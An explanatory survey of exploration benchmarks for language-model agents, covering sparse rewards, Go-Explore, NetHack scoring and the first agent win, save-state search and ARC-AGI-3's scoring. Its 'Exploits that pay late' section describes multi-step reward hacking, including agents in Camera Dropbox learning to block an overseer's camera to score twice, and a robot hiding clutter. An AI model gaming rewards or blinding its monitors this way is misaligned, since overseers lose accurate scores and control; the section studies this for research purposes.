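# Long-horizon exploration benchmarks for language model agents

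## Exploration, delayed reward and the benchmarks that test them

A long-horizon exploration benchmark is a test in which a computer program earns little or no reward until it has taken many correct actions, which it must discover as it goes. The best-known early examples are Atari video games, on which researchers trained programs by trial and error. Researchers now run language models on similar tests: the dungeon game NetHack, games with undisclosed rules, hacking challenges, and cyber ranges (simulated company networks where attacks do no harm).

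An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it observes, acts through a tool or a game command, and observes the result. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the observations and tools, stores any notes, and stops the run at a limit on steps, tokens or money. The full record of a run is its trajectory, and the program, test suite or judge that scores the run is the grader. The score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) concluded that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does.

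### A corridor with ten junctions

Reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. For example, an agent might have to cross a corridor with ten junctions and four possible actions at each, where one action leads on and the other three send it back to the entrance. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 10, and every earlier step gives 0. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at nearly every step, so it rarely shows whether an action helped. An agent that acts at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) chance of getting through on each attempt. If each correct action gave a reward of 1, the agent could learn the correct action at one junction at a time, with at most four tries at each, and would need at most forty attempts.

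Exploration means acting to learn what an environment contains or how it works, when the action itself brings no reward. Trying an unfamiliar action at the sixth junction is an example.

Now suppose the agent can instead take a reward of 1 at the entrance, which ends the run. Reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, usually discounts future rewards, so a reward *n* steps away counts for *g*ⁿ times its face value, with *g* between 0 and 1. To an agent at the entrance, the reward at the far end is then worth 10*g*¹⁰, which exceeds 1 only if *g* is above about 0.79. At *g* = 0.9 the far reward is worth about 3.5, so the agent should walk to it, but at *g* = 0.7 it is worth about 0.28, so the agent should take the 1. A greedy agent takes whatever looks best over the next step or few steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the extreme case, in which *g*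 is 0 and the effective horizon is a single step.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows the way through the corridor. An agent that does not know the way and walks at random can expect a reward of only about 0.00001 from the corridor, even with no discounting, so it also does better to take the 1. An observer therefore cannot tell from the score whether an agent took the 1 because it discounts future rewards heavily or because it does not know the way.

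Adding intermediate rewards can make matters worse. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. Rewarding the robot for getting closer, instead of only on arrival, turns a sparse reward into a dense one. But the dense reward can be deceptive, because the straight line towards the machine may lead to a dead end where a robot that follows the reward gets stuck.

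### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

Two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, drew attention to the problem of exploring when rewards are delayed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must carry out exact sequences of hundreds of actions between one reward and the next. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reported that standard reinforcement learning algorithms scored 2,500 or less on it and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames of play. Pitfall was harder still, with 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms. Many actions also lose a few points, so the algorithms learned to stand still or pace near the start, which was a sensible policy given the rewards they had encountered.

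The usual remedy was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. It raised the average score on Montezuma's Revenge to about 11,500 but left Pitfall at zero. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two causes, which they named detachment and derailment. In detachment, the algorithm uses up the bonus in one region and drifts to another. It has no memory of the promising edge it left, and no bonus remains there to draw it back. In derailment, the random actions that the algorithm takes to explore also disrupt its return to a distant state. If the way back takes 100 exact actions and the algorithm replaces each with a wrong one 10% of the time, it arrives in about three of every 100,000 attempts.

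Go-Explore separates returning to a known situation from exploring beyond it. It keeps an archive of the distinct situations it has reached and a way to reach each one. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring those that look promising, returns to it without any random actions, explores from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. The 2019 version shrank each game frame to an 11-by-8 grey image with a few brightness levels and treated frames with the same image as the same situation. A second phase then trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that could repeat the best trajectories when the game varied slightly.

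The corridor shows why this works. A new junction enters the archive although it pays nothing. If the program always explores from the furthest junction, it needs four random tries on average to reach the next, and so about forty for the whole corridor instead of a million. (This depends on the junctions looking different from one another.)

In the 2020 experiments, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall it scored 6,954, where earlier methods had scored nothing and the human average was 6,463. When Ecoffet and colleagues used knowledge of the game to describe places by room number, position, level and keys instead of by a shrunken image, the average on Montezuma's Revenge rose about fortyfold to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

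In these experiments, the program went back by restoring a saved state of the simulator, so the method may not carry over to other tests. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns using a learned policy, but an agent halfway through a single game of NetHack usually can't do either.

### Exploring within a single run

Go-Explore and its predecessors explored during training. They played a game repeatedly, and what they found changed the policy. A language model agent's weights are normally fixed during a test, so it must explore within one run, and it retains only what fits in its input or what the harness stores. Exploring within a run is a different ability from exploring during training, and a model that explored extensively over a long training process can still have little tendency to explore when it meets something new.

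Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured that tendency in a very simple setting, a row of buttons with different average rewards. The only reason to press a button that does not look best is to learn about its reward. They measured the share of buttons each model pressed at least once in 50 steps. With ten buttons, Google's Gemma2 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 65% of them and the 2-billion model tried 40%, even when they reasoned in writing before each choice. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45%. Coverage stopped growing after roughly ten steps because the models kept pressing the best button they had found. Further training by reinforcement learning increased exploration, but it was still less than optimal.

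Models also explored poorly in *Failing to Explore* (2026). In one of its search tasks, they often committed early to a local peak and spent most of their remaining budget on nearby points. Simple programs that explored first and exploited later beat them on every task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to look around without a task and scored them on the share of key objects, places and states they found. Their coverage was poor. The cause may be the one given in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), the habit of finishing a task in as few interactions as possible, which developers usually reward. It is unclear how far these findings hold for the strongest models of late 2026; the button experiment, at least, used small models from an older generation.

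Language models also changed the question in a more basic way, because they start with prior knowledge. A program that learned Montezuma's Revenge from scratch had to discover that keys open doors, but a language model has already read about keys and doors, and quite possibly a walkthrough of the game. If it has read the answer to the corridor, it walks straight through and collects the reward of 10 without exploring. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six game environments that includes NetHack, relies on games that generate new levels for each run, so a memorised solution is of little use. A model can still know the rules in advance, because they stay the same and players have explained them at length online.

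Models also do not reliably act on what they know. Paglieri and colleagues found that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly called such food very dangerous when asked. Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap in their button task, where the models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, yet in 64% of those cases they chose the greedy action. An agent may therefore score low because it failed to discover something or because it failed to use what it knew, and it may score high without discovering anything. Test designers can separate these cases by withholding the rules, or by comparing the same agent's performance with and without a guide.

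When almost no run reaches the end, designers give partial credit for how far the run got, called a progress score. If the agent sees that score during play, the reward is no longer sparse. Results also depend on how repeated runs are scored. Pass@1 is the average score of single runs, and best@k is the best score among *k* runs. An agent that gets through the corridor in one run out of ten on average has a pass@1 of 10% of the full score, but the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is about 65%.

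### Actions, tokens and human time

A task's horizon is the distance from the first action to its reward. Researchers measure it in actions, in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or in the time a skilled person would need, and these measures can give very different horizons for the same task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take human experts. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. By May 2026 METR considered its measurements above 16 hours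 unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer.

Even within software, the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

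Action counts are also an imperfect measure, because tasks with similar counts can differ in difficulty. TextWorld and Baba Is AI, two of the games in *BALROG*, each take on the order of a hundred turns, but people master TextWorld in minutes and Baba Is AI in hours. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body in a simulated world can break down after a few actions, while web agents cope with a similar number. Long runs are fragile in any domain because small errors compound. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 dependent steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and almost never completes 1,000.

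A run can also be long because it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that took 98 actions over 22 minutes and spent the last 81 turns waiting for a reply to a message it had sent to the wrong person. The paper distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes. Repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Token counts have the same problem, and they also grow when observations are wordy. The paper cites a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

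None of these units measures how sparse the reward is. In a task that takes a programmer sixteen hours, an agent may be able to check its progress by running a test every few minutes, while the ten-step corridor gives no feedback until the end. The number of consecutive actions an agent must take without any sign of progress is a more informative measure for exploration, but benchmarks seldom report it.

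### Exploits that pay late

An exploit is a way to raise the score without doing what the task was meant to require. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and can earn the reward by hiding things under tables. This exploit takes little foresight, but a delayed-payoff exploit requires several steps that earn nothing, or even lower the score, before the score rises.

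Farquhar and colleagues define a closely related problem, multi-step reward hacking, as an undesired strategy with a high total reward in which at least two steps were jointly necessary and individually insufficient. Unlike in a delayed-payoff exploit, the early steps can earn some reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) adds that each step may look innocuous by itself, and that an agent may defer the exploit until it has what it needs.

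Farquhar and colleagues compared agents with different optimisation horizons in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world. The intended task is to push one of two blocks into a hole, which earns 1 point. Each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, it can put both blocks into the hole and earn 2 points. Blocking the camera earns nothing in itself and lowers the total by a few hundredths of a point. Without discounting, the detour increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that optimised only its next step, guided by an overseer's estimate of how useful that step was, pushed in one block as intended. Agents with a longer optimisation horizon learned to block the camera.

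The experiment tests foresight separately from exploration. Its main agent used value iteration, which computes the value of every position directly from the rules of the grid, so it never had to discover that a block could hide the hole. A language model agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to discover this exploit by exploring, with no early sign that the effort was worthwhile, as with the reward at the end of the corridor.

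NetHack, the hacking challenges and the other tests raise two questions. The first is whether a high score shows sustained exploration, or whether prior knowledge, memory tools and a large budget can produce it without much exploring. The second is whether agents' runs would reveal an exploit with a delayed payoff if a test contained one. An agent that settles for the nearest reward never reaches such an exploit, so its not using the exploit is weak evidence that a more persistent agent wouldn't.

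## NetHack: the BALROG score and the first complete wins

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game that runs in a text terminal, where letters and punctuation marks stand for monsters, walls and objects. The player starts on the top floor and must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, more than 50 levels down, and carry it back out. From there the player goes through the Elemental Planes to the Astral Plane, and wins, or "ascends", by offering the Amulet at the high altar of the character's own god.

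In September 2026 a language model agent won NetHack by ascending, apparently the first to do so. That same month, agents that played more directly, one command after another, were still dying near the top of the dungeon. Most of what we can learn about exploration from NetHack comes from comparing these two results.

### One life in an unfamiliar dungeon

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so a player cannot memorise a route. It also shuffles what objects look like. A blue potion may heal the character in one game and poison it in the next, says Vladislav Kurenkov, who heads a research group at the institute AIRI, in Kommersant's September 2026 interview *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ*. Someone who has read every guide knows which potions exist but still has to identify them in each game.

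A NetHack player can learn what an unknown potion does by drinking it. Paglieri and colleagues describe a player who discovers in this way that a potion causes paralysis and later throws potions of the same kind at enemies. Drinking the first potion earns nothing and can be fatal if a monster is nearby, but the knowledge may decide a fight much later. Guides cannot replace this kind of exploration, because the effect of a given unidentified potion differs from game to game.

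A character who dies stays dead, and the next game begins at the top of a different dungeon. Many mistakes also turn fatal only much later. Hunger is the second most common cause of death among the bots that Kurenkov's group runs, with more than a thousand cases. He traces these deaths to the bot's failure to secure food several thousand turns earlier, when skipping a meal looked harmless and even saved a few turns.

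Human wins take between 10,000 and 100,000 turns on average, according to Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*. A turn is a tick of the game's clock, not an action. One agent they trained learned to wait 99 turns with three key presses, whereas looking through a menu takes several key presses and no turns. A game of 37,000 turns may therefore contain far fewer than 37,000 decisions, or more if the player uses menus heavily.

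### Bots, neural networks and the choice of reward

Küttler and colleagues turned the game into a research test in 2020 with the NetHack Learning Environment. It leaves the rules unchanged, gives a program the map, the latest message, the character's statistics and the inventory, and accepts 93 commands. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* that many simple acts take several commands in a row. To throw a dagger, a program has to send the throw command, then the dagger's inventory letter, then a direction.

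A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference set bots with hand-written rules against neural networks that had learned to play. The bots won, with a median game score more than four times as high. Kurenkov says that nothing overtook the winning bot, AutoAscend, until September 2026, but it never got halfway through the game in 109,000 attempts. Researchers also trained neural networks to imitate about 100,000 of AutoAscend's games, and the networks' performance levelled off below AutoAscend's.

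Training is difficult partly because of the choice of reward. A reward given only for ascending would be zero in every game a beginner plays, so researchers have often used the score NetHack displays, which goes up with kills, gold and depth. Matthews and colleagues call this score a flawed measure because a program can raise it forever by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. They instead used a reward for uncovering new parts of the map, which is finite, so a program eventually has to go deeper to get more reward.

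The new reward also had a side effect. The agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, seems to have learned always to go down and never to come back up. It entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts somewhere on levels 2 to 4, in fewer than half of its games, probably because it did not return for an entrance it had passed. It also made no progress in finding Sokoban, another branch, which a player enters by a staircase leading up.

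Matthews and colleagues then trained a two-part agent for 40 billion steps. One part repeatedly chose how to weight five rewards (uncovering the map, going back up, eating, improving armour and gaining experience), and the other acted on those weights. This agent visited both branches more consistently than the other agents and uncovered more of the map.

Matthews and colleagues concluded that the two-part agent beat the plain PPO agent because it explored more, rather than because the part doing the choosing could look further ahead. They tested this by varying the discount factor *g*. The plain agent did better as *g* rose to 0.9995, but its performance collapsed above that. At *g* = 0.9995, starvation 3,000 steps away still counts for about 22% of its face value, while at *g* = 0.99 it counts for less than a trillionth. The two-part agent's performance hardly depended on the discount factor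 of its choosing part. Even with that factor near 0.99, it beat the plain agent's best result. This evidence is about exploration during training, and a language model with fixed weights may have a different bottleneck, but it does suggest that long games are hard for reasons other than length.

### How BALROG runs and scores a game

BALROG, the suite that Paglieri and colleagues published in 2024, has six environments, and NetHack is among the hardest. In BabyAI, the agent follows written instructions in a small grid world. TextWorld is a text adventure, Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and Baba Is AI is a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. MiniHack consists of short tasks built from parts of NetHack, such as crossing a river of lava.

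At each step of a NetHack game, the agent receives a description of its surroundings in words, a map made of text characters, its inventory and its statistics, and replies with one command. If the command is invalid, the harness carries out a default action and reports the error. The agent also gets its last 16 observations, without the old inventories and statistics, which would take up too much room. In a game of 20,000 steps, that is less than a thousandth of the record. The map still shows the parts of the level the agent has explored, and the agent can use a command to attach a note to a level, but the harness gives it no place to keep a plan.

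To score a run, Paglieri and colleagues used a large collection of human games. For each dungeon level, they calculated the share of players who reached it and went on to win, and they did the same for each experience level, a measure of the character's strength that rises mostly with kills. An agent's progress score is the higher of two shares, one for the deepest dungeon level it reached and one for its highest experience level:

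progress = max(share for deepest dungeon level, share for highest experience level)

The starting position counts as 0% and ascending as 100%.

In the best single run of the original experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro, given an image of the map as well as text, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its average score and standard error over five runs were both 0.48%. The two are equal when only one run scores above zero, so this run scored about 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%. About one in forty human players who got that far went on to win. The score estimates a person's chance of winning from that point, not how much of the game the agent had completed.

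OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average, 1.57%. In the text-only version, seven of the thirteen models scored exactly zero, meaning they never got past the first dungeon level or the first experience level. Agents often walked up the stairs on the first level, which takes the character out of the dungeon and ends the game. Several of the models that did this gave the right answer when asked separately what would happen. Other agents died of overeating, although the prompt had warned them about it.

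Agents that fail in these ways already have the information they need, so such failures reveal little about exploration. Paglieri and colleagues found better evidence in TextWorld. In one of its games, the agent has to find a coin in a house of 40 rooms, and the shortest route takes 20 steps. GPT-4o, one of the two strongest models on TextWorld, found the coin once in 20 attempts. The agents returned to rooms they had already searched and missed whole areas. A simple rule such as "take the nearest unexplored door" would have covered the house.

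By September 2026, scores for language models that play directly had risen to 13%, according to Kurenkov, compared with about 8% for AutoAscend and 17% for a new agent trained by reinforcement learning. He called the comparison rough because the figures come from different sets of dungeons and different numbers of games. The language models were still dying on the first levels of the dungeon, so an agent can score 13% without seeing most of the game.

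### Diving and preparing

Experienced players gain experience levels, find armour, identify useful objects and build up a supply of food before they go deep into the dungeon. Of these, the progress score counts only experience levels, and only some of the time.

Suppose that 4% of the people who reached a certain depth went on to win, as did 2% of those who reached a certain experience level. An agent at both points scores 4%, the higher of the two. If it spends a thousand turns fighting until its experience level corresponds to 3%, and also finds good armour and a week's food, it still scores 4%. Taking one more staircase down would raise its score immediately. The score uses the greatest depth and highest experience level reached at any time, so an agent that dies just after arriving on a new dungeon level keeps the credit.

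The human data make this worse because most people who reach level 10 have presumably prepared for it, and the share who go on to win reflects that preparation. An agent that rushes to level 10 with a weak character gets the same score as a well-equipped human, although its chance of winning from there is close to zero. BALROG's prompt also encourages rushing down, since it sets the goal of getting as far as possible and advises the agent to look for the stairs down.

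An agent can also score without diving. Cupiał and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, in several conditions. Without training, but with ready-made skills to choose from, it reached an average depth of 2.45 and a progress score of 1.49%. After reinforcement learning with single commands, it reached an average depth of only 1.54 but a progress score of 1.94%. Since the trained version scored higher at a shallower depth, its points most likely came from experience levels. That fits the training reward, which was the change in NetHack's own score, because an agent can raise that score by killing monsters near the entrance.

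An agent can therefore earn a few per cent either by running downstairs or by fighting near the surface, without the long preparation that winning requires. BALROG's score is also much less sparse than a win. The agent sees its dungeon level and experience level at every step, which gives it a rough measure of progress, and the score can rise long before decisions about food matter. A low score is informative because an agent that cannot leave the first level cannot win. The score is less useful for judging whether an agent that has reached level 8 is playing in a way that could lead to a win.

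### Ready-made skills

Cupiał and colleagues measured how much the harness affects the result. They wrote a library of 78 skills, which are small programs for tasks such as exploring the level, fighting a nearby monster or putting on a helmet. Fourteen language models then played NetHack with single commands, with skills, and with both. An earlier agent, NetPlay, had also let a language model choose among coded skills, but without a systematic comparison of this kind. The averages for the fourteen models were as follows.

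| Available actions | Progress score | Deepest level | Tokens per game | Cost per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single commands | 0.69% | 1.19 | 6.72 million | $4.35 |
| Skills and single commands | 1.88% | 2.79 | 3.54 million | $1.36 |
| Skills only | 1.98% | 2.88 | 1.74 million | $0.59 |

Giving the same models skills instead of single commands nearly tripled their NetHack score and cut the cost by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and 3% of its games with single commands.

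When a model calls a skill to explore, a program written by people does the exploring, so success with skills does not show that the model has become better at it. The "explore" skill selects where to walk using a stored map, and other skills search rooms and corridors for hidden doors. With skills, GPT-5 succeeded almost every time in a set of MiniHack tasks that require little except finding a staircase among several rooms. The model still had to decide when to explore, fight or rest, but it no longer had to keep track of which rooms it had visited, which is where the agents in TextWorld went wrong.

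In one game, GPT-5 was inside a vault when a guard demanded that it drop its gold, but it had no skill for doing so. It made several useless calls, then used single commands to drop the gold and walk out, and went back to the "explore" skill. When Cupiał and colleagues removed whole groups of skills from the library, agents that could also use single commands generally coped better than agents that could not.

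None of the fourteen models came close to winning, and the setup made a win very unlikely. Each game stopped after 5,000 steps, which is fewer than most human wins take, or after 150 steps without progress. The agent saw only its two latest observations and a short history of its actions.

### The win of 21 September 2026

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes the first recorded win by a language model agent, as far as its author could determine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played version 3.6.7 as a dwarven Valkyrie, a strong fighter, and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. The game ran on Hardfought, a public server that records each finished game, so other people can check the result. Players on such a server also cannot simply copy a game and return to the copy after a mistake.

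In January, Kenny had built a harness by hand and tried several models in it, but they struggled. Kenny believed at the time that a language model would need a carefully designed interface to win. Astra wrote the harness for the winning run, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

The harness differs from BALROG's in almost every way. Astra received the terminal screen with some added structure. It could send several commands in one batch, call helper programs for tedious work, and keep its memory in files instead of in one very long conversation. It could also consult reference material, including NetHack's source code.

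Batching commands is useful because NetHack games are long. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, models that issued single commands used an average of 6.72 million tokens in games of at most 5,000 steps, or at least 1,300 tokens per step. At that rate, 37,140 steps would take about 50 million tokens. Batching is also dangerous, since a character who keeps walking down a corridor after a monster appears may die before the model receives another observation. Kenny describes Astra's method as batching without blindly holding down a key. Cupiał and colleagues' skill library addresses the same problem by interrupting a skill when the character loses health or a new enemy comes within reach.

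Files can help an agent avoid mistakes that would kill it thousands of turns later. An agent that sees only its last 16 observations has no record that it left spare food on level 4 or that a certain potion was poison, unless the game displays it. An agent with files can write down these facts and its plans, then look them up 10,000 turns later. Astra's helper programs did roughly what the 78 skills did for the other models, except that Astra could write a new program when it met a new kind of task.

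The source code contains the exact rules for every monster, object and spell, so Astra did not need to experiment to learn how the game works. Human players also read the source, and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) calls doing so practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. But the code does not show where the stairs are in a particular dungeon or what a blue potion does in a particular game. Astra still had to find these things out by playing, over tens of thousands of turns and with one life per game.

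Astra won one of its three attempts, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would be compatible with a rate of anything from under 1% to over 80%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that luck played a large part, describing the wins by Astra and earlier bots as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. But Kenny reports that Astra's first attempt also came close to winning, which would be unlikely if the win on the third had been a fluke.

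### Searching with saved games

Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software-testing tools, approached NetHack as a search for a sequence of inputs that wins the game. By November 2026 their system found one within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, the numbers that fix the dungeon and its random events. The median time when it succeeded was under two minutes. When the company began working on the game in 2020, only two bots had won, both in an earlier version, and one of them did it by predicting the game's random numbers.

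These figures measure something different from the one win in three attempts, although they look far better. Antithesis runs programs in an environment where the same inputs always produce the same result, so its search can return to a saved state of the game and try something else from there, as Go-Explore did on Montezuma's Revenge.

Suppose a game contains 50 dangerous moments, and a player has a 90% chance of surviving each. With one life, the player gets through all 50 in about 0.5% of games. A player who can save before each moment and reload after dying needs about 56 attempts on average, where each attempt covers a single moment. If the chance of survival drops to 50%, the player with one life succeeds about once in a quadrillion games, while the player who can reload needs about 100 attempts.

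Reloading also lets the search learn without lasting consequences. It can try an unknown potion, find that it is poison, and return to the moment before, still knowing what the potion does. It can follow a corridor to a dead end without using up food. It can also replay an unlucky fight with slightly different inputs, which lead to different random numbers. The hard part of exploring NetHack for an agent with one life is deciding which risks are worth taking to learn something, whereas a search with saved states mainly struggles to choose which of a vast number of states to continue from.

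The search also produces a different kind of result, a list of inputs that wins in one dungeon with one sequence of random numbers. The same list would soon kill a character in any other game. (Go-Explore's second training phase dealt with this problem.) Astra, by contrast, had to play well in a dungeon it had never seen before.

Knowledge of the game matters to Antithesis's result too. Ryan and colleagues describe their system as a way to write down part of a task and let search fill in the rest, and they credit the results to combining it with capable AI agents. The search does not depend on an easy character, whereas they say the earlier wins did. The result is impressive as a demonstration of search, but it does not show how a language model agent would explore when it can't undo its actions.

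### From 13% to a win

Astra's win counts as 100% on BALROG's scale, while Kurenkov put language models that play directly at 13% in the same month. Several differences could explain the gap, but the available evidence rules out some of them as the main cause.

The choice of character matters less than it seems. A Valkyrie is a good choice for a beginner, but Cupiał and colleagues also gave their agents a Valkyrie (a human one), and the average progress score stayed below 2%. Knowing the rules is probably not decisive by itself either. GPT-4o correctly answered all five questions that Paglieri and colleagues asked about common mistakes, but its agent still made two of those mistakes. The source code may have helped Astra with details that no model remembers reliably, but an agent that ignores what it already knows would gain little from having more information.

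Ready-made skills roughly tripled the average score of the models that Cupiał and colleagues tested, without any change to the models themselves, but only from 0.69% to 1.98%. Skills without a long memory and a high step limit were not enough for those models.

The step limit can make a win impossible whatever the agent does. An agent that has to stop after 5,000 steps also has little reason to store food or strengthen its character for the lower levels, so a short limit, like the progress score, encourages diving.

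BALROG scores are averages over 5 to 25 games per task, whereas the win is the best of three games. If Astra had died at 10% in both of its first two games, its average over the three would be 40%. That is still far above 13%, so extra attempts explain only part of the difference between the two figures.

That leaves the model itself and the harness it wrote, including its files and helper programs, and the two are hard to separate. Weaker models did not win with Kenny's hand-built harness in January, and a stronger model then wrote a better one. Running Astra in BALROG's standard set-up with a longer limit, then adding the files, the helpers and the source code one at a time, would show how much each contributes.

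The win is mixed evidence of exploration. Astra worked for 37,140 turns towards a reward that came only at the end, in a dungeon it had to map itself, where any of thousands of decisions could have ended the game. A greedy agent could not have done that. But Astra knew from the start what the reward was and roughly how to reach it. It did not have to discover that the Amulet exists, that it must be taken to an altar, or that starving is possible.

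The same limitation applies to delayed-payoff exploits. An agent that can follow a plan for tens of thousands of turns is persistent enough to carry out an exploit that is rewarded only after many steps, at least if it already knows the exploit exists. To find an exploit that nobody has described, an agent would have to work out unfamiliar rules for itself. NetHack is a poor test of that ability because its source code is public and players have been writing guides to it for decades.

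## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules the agent must discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of actions, and has to learn by playing what the actions do and how to win. The agent can't prepare as Astra could for NetHack, because most of the games are secret and have no published guides.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. In November a model scored 100%, but with a harness that preserves more of its earlier reasoning. Part of the rise therefore comes from better memory, and what we can infer about exploration from the scores depends on how large that part is.

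### How a game works

The grid has 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. At every turn the agent presses one of up to five keys, uses an undo command or clicks on any cell. Many games offer only some of these actions. Nothing changes between turns. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the benchmark, players should need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also published the games under codes instead of names, since a name could give away the idea behind a game.

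Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that random play sometimes completes, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers checked that random play could not beat any later level within a million steps. They also had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only games that at least two finished. The common claim that humans can solve every game therefore means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, though for many games six or more did.

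*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the public game g50t, in which the agent can "rewind" to create a ghost that repeats the path the agent has just taken. Suppose a simple level has one switch and a door that is open only while something stands on the switch. The agent presses the direction keys and learns which shape it controls. It steps on the switch and sees the door open, then steps off and sees it close. It then tries the action that rewinds. This puts the agent back where it started, which looks like a setback, but a ghost is now walking towards the switch. The solution is to walk to the switch, rewind, and go through the door while the ghost holds it open. Later levels need several ghosts at once.

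Walking to the switch and rewinding earn nothing and delay the agent's walk to the exit, but the agent can't complete the level without them. Using a block to hide the camera in Camera Dropbox was a similar detour, though in g50t the detour is the intended solution.

The only sign of progress is that the next level appears, so the reward is sparse, but the levels are short. In vc33, people complete the first level in fewer than five actions and the sixth in about 50. The rules are deterministic, so a single trial can show what an action does in a given situation. A mistake wastes a few actions but doesn't end the game. These games are hard because the agent doesn't know the rules, whereas NetHack is hard largely because it is long and a single mistake can end it.

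### What an exploratory action costs

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of actions the agent used on each level with the number used by the median person among those who completed that level on their first try at the game:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

If the human baseline is 40 actions and the agent takes 80, the level scores (40/80)² = 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and the official documentation both give 1.15.)

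Later levels count for more. In a game's average, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For three levels that score 1, 0.25 and 0, the game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.25

whereas an unweighted average would be 0.42. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 3/6, so very fast play on early levels does not make up for missing later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

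Every exploratory action counts toward the agent's total, and the first ones over the baseline lower the score the most. On a level with a baseline of 40, the 41st action lowers the score by about 5 percentage points and the 81st by 0.6. The people who set the baseline did not know the rules either, so it includes some exploring, and an agent can explore about as much as a typical person without losing points.

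An agent that plans ahead would experiment freely on the early levels. In a game with six levels, an agent that takes twice the human number of actions on level 1 loses less than 4 points of the game score. If it learns something there that lets it complete level 6, it can gain up to 29 points. But ARC Prize's standard prompt tells the agent only that it is playing a game and should win, not that using more actions can lower its score.

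Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so an agent can raise its score by learning more from each observation instead of collecting more. An agent that correctly guesses the rules from the first image also scores at least as well as one that discovers them efficiently.

The Foundation stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. Because the levels come in a fixed order, an agent stopped on level 2 cannot play the later levels, where it might have used what it had slowly learned. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because a level that took so many actions would earn less than 4% anyway. This reasoning holds for the level itself but leaves out the later ones.

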